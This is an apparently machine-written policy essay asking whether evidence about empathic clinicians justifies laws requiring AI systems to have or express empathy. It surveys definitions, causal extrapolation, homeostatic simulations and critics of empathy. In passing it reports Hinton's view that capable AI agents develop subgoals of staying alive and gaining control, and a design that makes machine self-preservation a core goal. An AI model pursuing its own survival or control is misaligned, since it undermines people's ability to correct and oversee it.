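# Whether the benefits of empathic clinicians justify empathy requirements in AI policy

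## The argument from the bedside to AI rules, and the terms it uses

Clinicians differ in how well they understand their patients and in how much of that understanding they show, and patients of more empathic clinicians tend to do somewhat better. People now take medical worries to chatbots too, and some infer from the clinical findings that the law should require AI systems to have empathy, or at least to show it. This inference involves two leaps, from a consultation between two people to a conversation with software, and from something beneficial to something compulsory.

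Suppose a woman opens her hospital's patient portal on a Friday evening and finds a biopsy report containing the word "carcinoma". The clinic is closed until Monday, so she pastes the report into a general-purpose chatbot and asks what it means. One reply correctly explains the term and lists the usual next steps. Another gives the same facts, but first acknowledges that reading this alone must be frightening and asks whether someone can be with her over the weekend. A regulator who prefers the second reply must still decide whether it should be illegal for a company's system to give the first. Comfort also has risks. The Hastings Center's *AI in Healthcare*, a bioethics briefing, says that conversations like hers may bypass clinicians altogether, and it raises the case of a person who delays urgent care after unsafe reassurance from a chatbot.

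### Four meanings of empathy

Cognitive empathy is recognising and understanding what another person feels. Affective empathy is being moved by what another person feels. *Your pain is not mine*, a critique of empathy in medicine, reports general agreement that the two are distinct and involve different neural networks, although they can operate together. Expressed empathy is words or behaviour that show understanding and concern, whether or not the other two kinds are present. A tired nurse may understand a patient's fear and share some of it but show nothing. A well-written form letter can express concern that nobody feels. The chatbot's kinder reply contains expressed empathy, but whether the software also has cognitive empathy depends on what counts as understanding.

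Clinical empathy is empathy that a clinician uses to help a patient. In *Empathy and quality of care*, Mercer and Reynolds (2002) define it as the ability to understand the patient's situation and feelings and what these mean to the patient, to express that understanding so that the patient can correct it, and to use it to help. A doctor who understands how frightened the woman is can help by calling the laboratory or giving her an earlier appointment, but the chatbot in her browser can do neither.

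Medicine has not settled whether empathy requires the clinician to feel anything. On Hojat's definition, which *The Jefferson Scale of Empathy* uses, empathy in patient care is mainly cognitive. It means understanding the patient's suffering, being able to communicate that understanding, and intending to help. Patients and practitioners interviewed for *Patient and Practitioner Perspectives on the Definition and Measurement of Therapeutic Empathy* thought it also involved emotional engagement, though not the same feeling as the patient's. Primary care clinicians in *Clinician views on optimism and empathy in primary care consultations* felt conflicted about emotional involvement, because empathy without feeling can look fake and too much feeling can contribute to burnout. Legislators who take the term from medicine therefore inherit a disagreement about feeling, the component of empathy that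 software most plausibly lacks.

In *What Is Required for Empathic AI?*, Schaich Borg and Read (2024) break empathy into 17 narrower capabilities rather than choosing among the definitions. These include knowing what a person believes, knowing what the person feels, having feelings of one's own in response, and taking appropriate action. They then ask which of these capabilities three medical uses would need. An OpenAI research grant partly supported Schaich Borg's work.

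A question answerer, which is what the woman used on Friday, strictly needs only four of the 17 capabilities. It must work from some model of her situation, communicate that model to her, act suitably and have the intended effect on her. A care assistant, such as a device that reminds a person with dementia to take medicine or helps him find his way home, needs nine, including accuracy and some knowledge of what he can see and hear. Both kinds of system may benefit from mimicking feelings, but neither needs to have them. The third kind, a care provider, is meant to make patients feel that someone truly cares for them, as in psychotherapy or the long-term treatment of chronic illness. Schaich Borg and Read say it needs 14 capabilities, including real feelings and conscious awareness.

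These counts come from reasoning about the uses, and Schaich Borg and Read say that researchers do not yet have the evidence to tell which combinations are necessary, helpful or harmful. Their list for the care provider also assumes that patients must feel cared for to get the medical benefit, a claim they regard as open to question. I think the general point still holds, because it requires only that the uses differ. A clause ordering AI systems to "be empathic" would require very different things of a question answerer and a therapist. Another problem with such a clause is that one product can change roles without anyone altering it. If the woman returns to the same chatbot every night through months of chemotherapy, she is no longer using it as a question answerer.

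### What a rule could demand, and of which systems

An empathy requirement is a binding rule or standard that makes empathy a condition for building, selling or using an AI system. One form, a capacity requirement, would require the system to have empathy and not only display it. Schaich Borg and Read write that nobody currently knows how to build a system that cares about people as people care about each other, and that it may never be possible. A capacity requirement that included affective empathy would therefore amount to a ban today. A weaker form, an expression requirement, would require only that the system's responses show empathy. Developers could start complying at once because language models already write such responses.

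A human-provision requirement instead obliges the care service to make sure that people in care can receive empathy from a human. Under such a rule, the hospital would have to staff a telephone line on Friday evening, but the chatbot would not have to express empathy. A legislature could adopt this requirement alongside an expression requirement or instead of one.

The scope of a rule matters as much as its content. A rule could cover only health tools, only companion products (apps that people use for continuing friendship or romance), or all general-purpose systems. Evidence from clinics applies most directly to health tools, but a rule limited to them would not cover the woman with the biopsy report, because she used an ordinary chatbot. A rule broad enough to cover her conversation would also apply when the same model repairs a spreadsheet, and studies of doctors are irrelevant to that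 task. Three kinds of demand and three scopes make nine possible rules, and a good argument for one may not justify another.

### The argument in six steps

Written out in full, the inference from the bedside to a legal duty looks like this:

1. Patients of empathic clinicians do better than patients of less empathic ones.
2. The clinicians' empathy causes the difference.
3. An AI system's empathy would cause the same benefit.
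4. A rule would produce that empathy, and not merely high scores on the regulator's test.
5. The gains would exceed the costs, and would beat what other rules could achieve.
6. So the law should require empathy of AI systems.

Howick, Morley and Floridi argue in *An Empathy Imitation Game* that an artificial carer that cannot empathise starts at a large disadvantage, because patients prefer empathic practitioners and do better under their care. They propose a test modelled on Turing's, in which patients would fill in the CARE measure, a questionnaire on how well a practitioner listened and understood, after seeing a human doctor and after using an artificial carer. Researchers would then compare the scores. They do not propose a legal mandate, and they say that however safe, effective and empathic artificial carers become, it does not follow that anyone should use them.

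The philosopher of science Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, points out that a conclusion is only as secure as its weakest premise. When several premises are uncertain, the conclusion is usually less secure than that. If each of the first five steps had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 per cent.

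Each step can be false even if the earlier ones are true. Step 1 is false if patients think more highly of empathic clinicians but get no healthier. If they do get healthier, step 2 may still be false, because recovering patients may give their doctors higher ratings, or a clinic's longer appointments may lead to both kinder conversations and better diagnoses. Both steps depend on how much clinicians' empathy improves patients' health after researchers account for such explanations.

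Even if empathy itself causes the benefit at the bedside, it may do so only because the person showing it also examines, prescribes and follows up. In that case, the same words from software would achieve little, and step 3 would fail. Experiments can directly test whether the benefit carries over to an AI speaker.

Step 4 concerns the rule itself. Developers would build to whatever test the regulator adopts, and Schaich Borg and Read point out that empathy tests often don't match the definitions of empathy they are supposed to measure. One common kind asks people to identify the emotions in pictures of faces. A system could pass it by labelling the faces correctly without understanding what the people pictured believe or why they are upset. Assessing this step requires looking at what a regulator could measure in an AI system and at the nearest precedent, which is what happened when health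 systems required empathy of clinicians.

A rule that works as planned can still fail at step 5, for instance if warm replies keep enough people from calling a doctor. Its drawbacks also depend on what changes when one system speaks to millions of people, who is responsible for what it says, and how easily empathy can be used to manipulate them. Existing rules matter at this step too, because a duty of disclosure or a right to reach a human might provide most of the benefit with fewer drawbacks.

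Step 6 looks like a formality after that, but it needs a premise of its own, that the state may compel whatever does more good than harm. Someone could accept every figure and hold that manners are no business of the law. (The failure of the argument would not refute its conclusion, either. One may favour a requirement on grounds of dignity, which the six steps leave out, so the wider cases for and against requiring empathy are not just disputes about clinical evidence.)

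### How to judge an extrapolation

Step 3 is an extrapolation, an inference that an effect found in one setting will occur in another. Philosophers of science have studied such inferences mostly in the context of development aid and animal experiments, but Trott suggests in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that many difficulties in research on language models have the same form.

Cartwright separates three claims that policy papers tend to run together: that something works somewhere, that it works in general, and that it will work for us. A randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, is good at establishing that something works somewhere. She shows why with a simple equation:

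$$Y(u) = a(u) + b(u)X(u) + W(u)$$

In the clinical case $Y(u)$ is the health of patient $u$, $X(u)$ is how empathic the consultation was, $a(u)$ is a baseline and $W(u)$ collects the other causes. The important term is $b(u)$. It stands for all the supporting factors that must be in place before empathy can do anything for that patient. If chance decides who gets an empathic consultation ($x$) and who an ordinary one ($x'$), then $a$, $b$ and $W$ do not differ on average between the groups, and the difference in average health reduces to

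$$T = \langle b(u)\rangle\,(x - x')$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over the patients in the trial. A positive $T$ shows that empathy helped there, on average, though some of those patients may have had a negative $b$. It is no evidence about people typing to a chatbot unless the same equation holds for them, and the trial cannot establish that.

Cartwright's main example is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which taught mothers about feeding and supplied extra food. Evaluators attributed half to three quarters of the fall in malnutrition in its areas to this and other nutrition programmes. Bangladesh copied the design, but after six years malnutrition was as common in the project areas as outside them, even though carers had learned some of the lessons. Families often gave the child the project's food instead of the usual ration, which went to someone else.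 Men did the shopping, and in many joint households the mother-in-law ran the kitchen. A principle that could hold in both places is that it helps to teach whoever controls the child's food, who in Tamil Nadu was the mother.

Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie built a checklist on such cases in their book *Evidence-Based Policy*. According to Weinberger's (2014) review of the book, a policymaker must show that the cause worked in the study population, that it can play the same causal role in the new one, and that the supporting factors are present there. Meeting these conditions shows only that the cause will help at least some people in the new population, and it could still do more harm than good overall. Which supporting factors are needed depends on how the cause works. Hardie (2012) gives the example of security cameras, which need police nearby if they work by making arrests likely. If they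 work by deterrence, it may not matter whether a court would accept the footage. Similarly, if empathy helps because patients disclose more, someone must be able to use what they disclose, but if it helps by calming them, the words might be enough.

I think Weinberger's main complaint about the book is the crux of step 3. The success in Tamil Nadu can be summarized as "teach the person who controls the food" or "teach the person who supervises the child". These summaries are equally abstract but give different advice for Bangladesh, and studying Tamil Nadu more closely will not show which to use. The clinical findings have the same ambiguity. They can be summarized as showing that patients benefit from kind words from a knowledgeable source, which a chatbot might be, or from the concern of someone responsible for their care, which a chatbot is not. Weinberger recommends experiments that measure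 how much of an effect passes along each causal path.

Daniel Steel's *Across the Boundaries* (2008) offers a more specific procedure, comparative process tracing. Russo's review, *Comparative process tracing* (2009), explains that researchers first learn the mechanism in the population already studied, then compare it with the new population at the points where the two are most likely to differ. Steel's example is aflatoxin, a mould toxin that causes liver cancer in laboratory animals. Exposed people also had more liver cancer, but many carried hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. In Steel's solution, as Khosrowi's *Extrapolation of causal effects* (2019) describes it, researchers need not trace the whole human mechanism if they can check a late stage through which any influence of the toxin must pass. If the toxin's effect reaches that stage in people as it does in animals, earlier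 differences have not blocked it.

For the chatbot, a rough chain would run from the reply to feeling understood, then to sharing more and worrying less, then to keeping appointments and taking medicine, and finally to health. The chatbot and the clinician seem most likely to differ in whether the patient believes that anyone cares, and in whether anyone acts on what she shares. A late check would be whether she attends her appointment on Monday, which doesn't require settling what the software feels. It is an imperfect bottleneck, since calm might help her health by some other route. Steel's inference also assumes that the paths do not have opposing effects, and a comforting reply could both calm her and persuade her that the appointment can wait.

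Khosrowi doubts that the procedure helps much with untried policies if researchers rely on statistical data alone. People had already been exposed to aflatoxin, so researchers had human data to examine. Where nobody has yet handed out bed nets, local statistics cannot show whether people would hang them over beds or fish with them. Handing some out to see would make the original study unnecessary. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. Khosrowi thinks researchers might avoid it by asking people what they would do with a net, though the answers may be unreliable. The circle is less of a problem for a regulator because chatbots are already in use. A trial that gave users warm or flat replies and followed their health would be better evidence for step 3 than another study of doctors.

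Such a trial would still not settle step 4. Steel calls an intervention structure-altering when it changes the causal mechanism it was supposed to exploit. An expression requirement might do this. While warmth is optional, a patient can take a kind sentence as a sign that someone, or at least some designer, had her in mind. Once the law requires that sentence in every reply, it is no longer evidence of that. This is conjecture, but an ordinary trial could not rule it out, because the change would appear only after the rule covered everyone.

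## The case for requiring empathy in AI

People say that AI needs empathy because of two different worries, and one can accept either without the other. Some researchers fear that a machine that understands people but feels nothing for them will eventually harm them, so they want machines to have feelings or a functional equivalent. That worry could support a capacity requirement. The second worry is about the conversations that chatbots already have with sick people, and it supports at most an expression requirement.

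### Machines that understand without caring

*Preventing antisocial robots* (Christov-Moore, Reggente et al., 2023) argues that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on recognising emotions and responding suitably, and has neglected affect. The paper argues that this encourages sociopathic behaviour, because a sociopath may read other people well but feels little or no concern about their pain. Because AI systems are becoming able to do irreversible harm, it concludes that protecting people requires AI to have affective empathy as well, and that such AI must itself be vulnerable.

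In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable suggests that a hospital program that schedules surgery might start to favour patients whose insurance pays more over patients who are sicker. Jonas Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, told her that a model flexible enough to do useful things its makers did not anticipate can also do harmful things they did not anticipate, so they cannot write a rule for every case. Sympathetic phrasing would not help, because the program could apologise to a sicker patient and still move them down the list.

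The proposed remedy originates in Man and Damasio's *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). They suggest that an intelligent agent should have self-preservation as its overarching goal, as living things do. Animals survive through homeostasis, which keeps internal conditions such as temperature within a range compatible with life. A machine's designers could choose some internal variables as its "health" and train it to keep them in balance. They would then connect those variables to other people. Damasio told Crable that the machine must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". Damasio holds a US patent on the idea.

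Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested this second step in small simulations. The simplest is based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent has food and at each step either eats or passes it to a partner, who can do nothing. Each agent's energy is high or low, and high energy falls to low with a probability of 0.1 per step unless the agent gets food. The agent with the food learns to reduce a quantity called drive, which is larger when energy is low:

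$$D = D_{\text{self}} + w\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

In the condition that Yoshida and Man call cognitive empathy, the agent could observe its partner's energy, but the partner's hunger did not count towards the agent's own drive ($w = 0$). In the affective condition, it did ($w = 0.5$). Agents that only observed their partners did not learn to share food, while agents with coupled drives did. Agents with coupled drives that could also observe their partner's energy passed food more selectively, when the partner needed it.

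Yoshida and Man also ran a harder version in which the agent had to carry food across a grid and infer its partner's energy from outward signals. It learned to interpret those signals from how its own states produced them. The pair survived an average of about 350 steps with cognitive empathy alone, more than 2,100 with coupling, and more than 2,600 with both.

In the simplest game, low energy adds about 2.94 to an agent's drive. If the agent's energy is high and its partner's is low, passing the food gives the agent a one in ten chance of dropping to low energy, which raises its expected drive on the next step by about 0.29. With $w$ at zero, nothing offsets that increase, however clearly the agent perceives its partner's hunger. With $w$ at 0.5, the partner's recovery is worth 1.47 to the agent, so it does better by sharing.

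The term added to the same equation rewards an agent for its partner's welfare, and a programmer could write it without mentioning feelings or vulnerability and get the same behaviour. The simulations therefore don't show whether the motive to help has to be anything like a feeling. They do support the claim that information without a motive produces no help, but that claim is close to true by construction.

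A vulnerable machine also has needs that can compete with the patient's. When both agents in the game are low on energy, the one with the food values eating it at 2.94 and passing it at only 1.47, so on a one-step calculation it eats first. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, found a similar limit in another simulation. Coupled agents fetched and carried food for a partner when their own energy demands were low, but coupling did not guarantee a rescue when those demands rose. Sanyal explicitly makes no claim about empathy, and none of these agents was a language model.

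In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) try to explain how care could arise without a programmer setting $w$. Their agent is part of a world that can damage it, and it will drift towards breakdown unless it acts. To survive for long, it must keep many possible futures open, a capacity they call empowerment. Other agents can add to or reduce its possible futures, so protecting those agents can help it survive. An agent may come to treat reliable partners as extensions of itself.

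Christov-Moore and his co-authors name eldercare as one use for empathic robots, but it is a hard case for their theory. They say that cooperation benefits agents that are sufficiently interdependent, yet the people who most need care often have little to offer in return. A man with advanced dementia, for example, does little to widen a robot's options and is hard to predict. If the robot's concern grows out of mutual dependence, he seems likely to get less of it than a healthy colleague would.

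If a capacity requirement called for conscious affect, companies that met it might create machines that suffer. *Artificial consciousness*, a review of whether ethical AI needs consciousness, reports a proposal to halt research on artificial consciousness until 2050 for this reason. Such a requirement would legally oblige companies to build what that moratorium would forbid.

### Hinton's "maternal instincts"

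Geoffrey Hinton, who received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, also wants AI to care about people, but for a different reason. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that capable AI agents will quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports that Hinton concluded people should not try to dominate such systems. He knows of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, a baby controlling its mother, so he wants companies to give AI "maternal instincts".

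Hinton has repeated the proposal several times in 2026. In Toronto, he said that AIs must care more about people than about themselves, and called the idea "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. After he spoke in New York, cognitive scientists argued over whether AI is a new kind of being or a prediction tool, as TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) recounts. In an October interview covered by IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026), he again said that people should make AIs "really care about us".

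Hinton lists self-preservation among the dangers, whereas the homeostasis researchers Man and Damasio make it the foundation of their design. In terms of the equation above, Hinton wants $w$ to be greater than 1, so that a person's trouble outweighs the machine's own, but Yoshida and Man used 0.5. A legislator who cited both sides as support for "empathy in AI" would be combining a design that relies on self-preservation with one in which it is a threat.

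IBTimes UK points out that nobody has shown how to build a maternal instinct. The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that in humans it depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. Boran cites him in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (2026) and argues for governance and accountability instead. Hinton seems less sure than he was that the instinct would last. In 2025 he expected most caring AIs to keep it because they would not want people to die. By October 2026 he was questioning whether it could last in systems that can rewrite their own code, according to a news agency report relayed in EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026).

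### What a clinical analogy could add

Christov-Moore and his co-authors reason from sociopathy and the biology of self-regulation, and Hinton reasons from one family relationship. Neither argument relies mainly on clinical trials, so both would be about as strong even if every trial of clinicians' empathy found no benefit to patients.

Studying clinicians could still test the claim about sociopathy. Many doctors and nurses understand their patients well but feel little for them, because of temperament or exhaustion. If understanding people without feeling for them is dangerous, we would expect these clinicians to neglect or mistreat patients more often than equally skilled colleagues do, especially when nobody is checking. Trials of whether a warm consultation reduces pain do not test this.

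Hojat's definition of empathy includes an intention to help. If clinicians who have that intention but share little of their patients' feelings treat people well, a machine may need only something that serves the same function as that intention. The simulations are also compatible with this possibility.

Medicine offers another model of a more capable party serving a less capable one. A patient who knows far less than her surgeon can refuse the operation, get a second opinion or complain to a regulator, whether or not the surgeon loves her. Hinton could reply that surgeons are not vastly more intelligent than their patients and cannot rewrite themselves. That reply is reasonable for the future systems he fears but weak for the chatbots patients use now.

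### Equal standards for a substitute

The case for requiring AI to express empathy draws more directly on clinical practice. Several of the works discussed here supply premises for a binding rule, but none argues for one, so the argument below is a reconstruction.

The case for requiring empathy starts from the fact that chatbots now do some of the work clinicians did. *The compassion illusion*, an article on artificial empathy, says therapeutic chatbots that offer cognitive-behavioural support with warmth and validation can improve access where human therapists are scarce. The woman with the biopsy report might once have waited for an explanation from a nurse, whose professional code would have called for compassion. Instead, a chatbot explained it to her on Friday evening. Proponents argue that if a company's product takes over part of a nurse's work, the patient should keep the protections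 that came with the nurse.

Holding software to the same standard as people may require different rules. When software replaces a taxi driver, it must still stop at red lights, but the eyesight test has to become a test of whether its sensors detect pedestrians. Limits on working hours become unnecessary because software does not get tired. Someone defending an expression requirement would compare compassion to the eyesight test. A regulator cannot make a chatbot feel concern, but it could require replies that have the same effect on a frightened patient as a considerate nurse's words.

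Human empathy is scarce, which strengthens the case for requiring it in AI. The best-known statement of this point is *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues. People tire of empathising, avoid doing it for strangers and favour their own group. When Inzlicht and colleagues tried ChatGPT with prompts based on classic psychology experiments, its expressions of empathy did not decline over time or favour one group over another. These were informal tests of an early system. They also mention a study that rated its replies to patients above physicians', but they consider it more important to learn whether recipients feel cared for. They set aside whether AI can really empathise, and say that using it without telling people what it is would be dishonest and manipulative. Their worries include users who come to find ordinary human empathy disappointing, and systems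 that validate harmful behaviour. They end by welcoming research into how to design such systems well. Someone could agree with the whole article and still oppose any requirement that AI be empathic.

The steadiness that Inzlicht and his colleagues praise also conflicts with the capacity version. Current chatbots do not tire of being kind partly because they have no needs of their own to protect. Man and Damasio want to give machines such needs. A law that required both this vulnerability and inexhaustible patience might impose conflicting requirements.

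The argument from equal standards has a clear advantage over the inference from clinical outcomes because it doesn't need a large health benefit. Few people would excuse a doctor for being callous about a cancer diagnosis just because a trial had found that callousness didn't affect survival. Patients are owed some consideration even if it doesn't improve their health, and a defender can say that this is still true when a hospital uses software for the conversation.

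But the comparison with the eyesight test depends on what the duty of compassion is for. If its purpose is to help patients feel understood and cope with bad news, suitable words from a machine might be enough, and experiments could test this. If patients are owed the attention of someone who is able to care about them, words alone cannot fulfil the duty, and requiring a human provider is the closer equivalent. Wenger, Cameron and Orlandi, in a chapter on human and AI empathy, deny that either is simply superior and recommend comparing what each offers the recipient in a particular situation. On that view, the requirements might reasonably be different when a chatbot explains a laboratory term at midnight than when someone is dying.

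The argument also has to justify compulsion. Writers on this subject often say "must" without meaning a legal duty. Schaich Borg and Read quote one who claims that an AI "must use empathy to make decisions" if it is to achieve general intelligence, which is a claim about engineering. The 2023 paper's "must" is a call to prevent harm, and Hinton's proposal is addressed to developers. (He supports stronger regulation of AI too, but that does not make maternal instincts a proposed legal standard.)

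The best reason for a binding rule is probably that some patients cannot choose which system they use. A person who dislikes a general chatbot's manner can try another. Someone who must use her hospital's chatbot to report symptoms or ask about a test result usually cannot, and the hospital may have chosen it for its price. A minimum standard for such chatbots would protect patients who cannot switch to a competitor.

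## The case against requiring it

A patient who has to use her hospital's chatbot may need protection, but that doesn't mean she needs an empathic chatbot. Some opponents of an empathy requirement want her to be able to reach a person. Others think courtesy and competence matter more than empathy, even in a doctor. A third group would put legal duties on the company behind the software. These proposals compete with one another because they rest on different views of what empathy does in medicine.

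### Empathy from a person

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, call empathic AI "impossible, immoral, or both". They concede that software may become good at cognitive empathy, but argue that it lacks emotional resonance with patients and any motive to help them, so it could care for them only by accident. On their account, ill people benefit from feeling that someone is paying attention to them and worrying about them. A patient with dementia who believes that a chatbot is worried about her may feel better, but only because it has deceived her. A patient who knows that nobody is worried probably won't get the same benefit. Montemayor and colleagues would accept a "smart journal" that helps informed patients reflect on their feelings, but they object to calling it empathy because health systems are under pressure to pay for fewer staff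 hours, and the label could lead the public to expect less empathy from people.

Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, argues instead from what empathy requires of the giver. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, 2024), which Perry co-wrote, explains the reasoning. Human empathy is scarce, so when someone makes the effort to empathise, the recipient learns that she matters to that person. A chatbot's reply takes essentially no effort, and it would respond as warmly to anyone else, so its kindness doesn't show that she matters to it. This objection would apply even to a machine with real feelings if its sympathy were unlimited.

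Perry's argument fits friendship better than medicine. A nurse is paid to be attentive to every patient on the ward, including those she dislikes, so her kindness is weak evidence that any one of them is special to her. It shows that she spent ten minutes with this patient that she could have spent elsewhere. If patients value that time, the law should secure it and leave the wording to the nurse, because a kind sentence required by law would mean little from either a nurse or a chatbot.

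The usual reply to both arguments is that patients may benefit from expressed empathy alone. In one version of this reply, *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a 2026 protocol for a review of research, points out that "AI cannot feel" sets a stricter standard than the mainly cognitive definitions normally used in health care. But we cannot learn from a definition whether patients get better.

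The more important version is about outcomes, and Montemayor and colleagues' account allows for it. They say that the giver of empathy needs no particular conscious experience, and that the clinical benefits require the recipient to feel empathised with. Experiments can test whether a patient feels that way when she knows she is talking to software, although the paper presents its obstacle as one of principle. Inzlicht and colleagues report some evidence that people benefit from expressions of empathy they believe are simulated, and compare this to becoming absorbed in a fictional television character. People value identical replies more when they think a human wrote them, according to BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025), a summary of research by Perry's group, but a less valued reply may still help.

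Rubin and colleagues cite a study of internet-based therapy with some support from a therapist. Patients' relationship with the program predicted how much their symptoms improved, while their relationship with the therapist predicted whether they kept to the treatment or dropped out. These are correlations from one kind of treatment, but they suggest software and people may help patients in different ways.

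The same paper classifies patients by how much they want practical tools and how much they want human connection. AI can meet the first desire better than the second, though patients may misjudge which they need. People call crisis helplines mainly to have someone to talk to, and Rubin and colleagues worry that repeat callers could deteriorate if they reached only a bot. They also say most of their proposal is theoretical.

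If empathy in care must come from people, the clinical evidence supports a human-provision requirement. Such a rule does not depend on step 3 of the argument, because it gives patients the same kind of empathiser that the clinical studies examined. It still depends on the benefit being real and on the rule producing that benefit. A hospital could comply by staffing its Friday telephone line with someone too exhausted to listen. The University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* blames systems that prevent clinicians from "being human", and recommends adequate consultation time, less paperwork and action on the causes of burnout. These measures cost far more than adding a sympathetic sentence to a chatbot's replies.

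That difference helps explain why defenders of human care distrust expression requirements. Wagner (2026), in *Why care resists coding*, fears that patient-facing AI will gradually change what hospitals count as good care, from responding to a particular patient to following an adequate procedure. He describes a discharged patient who gets automated messages asking about pain and fever. The system may catch a warning sign, but no professional is there to notice what the patient leaves out or to answer for a wrong interpretation. An expression requirement could make this worse if a hospital treated the required sympathy as fulfilling its duty to care. Wagner accepts AI that assists clinicians, provided they remain answerable.

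A rule requiring human care cannot create therapists where there are none. A clinic that cannot afford the required staff might switch off its chatbot and leave patients with neither. Human therapists also vary in how well they do this work. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a review of 101 articles, found that 29 raised empathy or the lack of humanness. One of the reviewed articles says that AI may lack a good clinician's "touch", but that not all clinicians have it either and AI could make care less variable.

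### Partiality, courtesy and competence

The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2011) and the psychologist Paul Bloom (2014) each published an essay called *Against Empathy*. They object mainly to using affective empathy, even when it is human and sincere, as a guide to moral decisions. People feel more for those who are near, familiar or like themselves, and one identifiable sufferer can move them more than a thousand unseen ones. Prinz also argues that moral judgement doesn't depend on empathy, since we can condemn an act without sharing any victim's feelings. Bloom prefers compassion guided by reason, which means caring about people without having to feel what they feel.

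Inzlicht and colleagues cite experiments by Batson and colleagues (1995) in which people broke norms of fairness to benefit someone they empathised with. In a hospital, this could mean moving a familiar patient up a waiting list ahead of sicker strangers.

Extending the equation from Yoshida and Man's simulations shows how a machine could acquire the same fault. Their agent had one partner. If it has several, its drive becomes

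$$D = D_{\text{self}} + \sum_i w_i D_i$$

where $D_i$ is the need of person $i$ and $w_i$ is how much that need counts. Suppose a hospital robot gives a weight of 0.5 to the patient it looks after and 0.02 to each of ten equally ill patients on another ward. Relieving its own patient then counts for 0.5 and relieving all ten of the others counts for 0.2, so it helps the one. A designer could give everyone the same weight, but that would be impartial concern, which is roughly what Bloom recommends in place of empathy.

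This objection is strongest against a capacity requirement for systems that allocate something scarce, such as operations or ambulances. It is weaker against a requirement about how a chatbot talks to one frightened person, because being kind to her doesn't disadvantage anyone else. The objection also depends on how the law defines empathy. Jeffrey (2016) complains in *Empathy, sympathy and compassion in healthcare* that research reports use those three terms interchangeably. A law that used "empathy" in the mainly cognitive sense of Hojat's definition might require something close to what Bloom calls compassion.

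Bloom also co-wrote *In praise of empathic AI* with Inzlicht and colleagues. This is consistent with his criticism of empathy, which is that feeling another's pain can bias a person's judgement, because the paper is about how expressions of empathy help the person who receives them. Software that expresses sympathy without feeling it might avoid that bias. In the paper's informal tests, ChatGPT did not unfairly favour people to whom it had expressed empathy, and its explanation cited norms of fairness. Bloom can therefore welcome empathic chatbots while opposing any attempt to make machines feel, and the paper does not commit him to requiring chatbots to express sympathy.

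A chatbot is equally warm to everyone. Perry thinks this makes its warmth worthless as a sign that the recipient matters, but from Bloom's point of view it removes a source of injustice. Inzlicht and colleagues themselves note that recipients may feel most cared for when someone has willingly made an effort for them, though they call this an open empirical question. The answer may vary with the setting. We mostly want impartiality from whoever decides the order of an emergency queue, but a dying patient may want to matter to someone in particular.

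Other critics doubt that doctors need empathy as much as the profession assumes. Smajdor, Stöckl and Salter (2011), in *The limits of empathy*, argue that empathy, as people commonly understand it, is "neither necessary nor sufficient" to guarantee good medical or ethical practice. They add that it is unclear what empathy is and whether it can be taught. In a passage quoted in ShockMD's blog post *Empathy or Etiquette*, they describe doctors who avoid a patient's eye and talk over him. Ordinary courtesy would have prevented this, though people call it a failure of empathy. A surgeon at the end of a long shift can still treat a patient courteously and competently, even if she cannot imagine his life.

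On this view, accuracy comes first for the woman with the biopsy report. The chatbot should explain "carcinoma" correctly, say what the report leaves uncertain and tell her which symptoms cannot wait until Monday. Courtesy might still require it to acknowledge that the news is frightening. An essay by a British blogger, excerpted in Ethical Psychology's *Doctors and empathy* (2014), says that at one level acknowledging suffering is a "banal social convention". A courtesy rule and a modest expression requirement could therefore require the same sentence, although only the second might also require the chatbot to sound moved. The essay adds that at another level empathy is inseparable from the moral obligation to care. If so, patients who complain that a doctor lacks empathy may mean that the doctor does not care, and better manners would not resolve that complaint.

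Jodi Halpern, the psychiatrist who co-wrote the 2021 paper with Montemayor, gives the most developed reply to the case for etiquette. She holds that empathy is part of competence because it guides what the clinician notices and asks. Montemayor and colleagues define clinical empathy as emotion-guided imagining of what a situation feels like or means to a particular patient, which may differ from how the doctor would feel in her place. Although the doctor cannot resonate with her at will, he can choose to pay attention and try to imagine her situation. This often leads to resonance, which helps him imagine her situation better.

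A patient who is both exhausted and depressed may have become exhausted first, stopped working and then grown depressed. Or she may have woken exhausted each morning at the thought of her life and then lost the motivation to work. The doctor needs to know which came first, but patients often don't volunteer such things. They drop hints, perhaps saying with obvious anxiety that a headache "just kept coming back", and reveal more only if they sense that the doctor has noticed that the headache matters. A courteous doctor could miss the hint, write down "recurrent headache" and move on.

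The paper gives two further ways in which empathy helps. Patients do not follow about half of medical recommendations as prescribed, but they are more likely to follow them if they trust the doctor. A major predictor of trust is whether the doctor seems genuinely worried when the patient describes something worrying. Cancer patients who felt that their doctor empathised when discussing the diagnosis also sought treatment and support groups more actively. The paper gives no effect sizes for these studies. The doctor's apparent worry also may not cause the trust, since patients who already trust a doctor may be quicker to see worry in his face.

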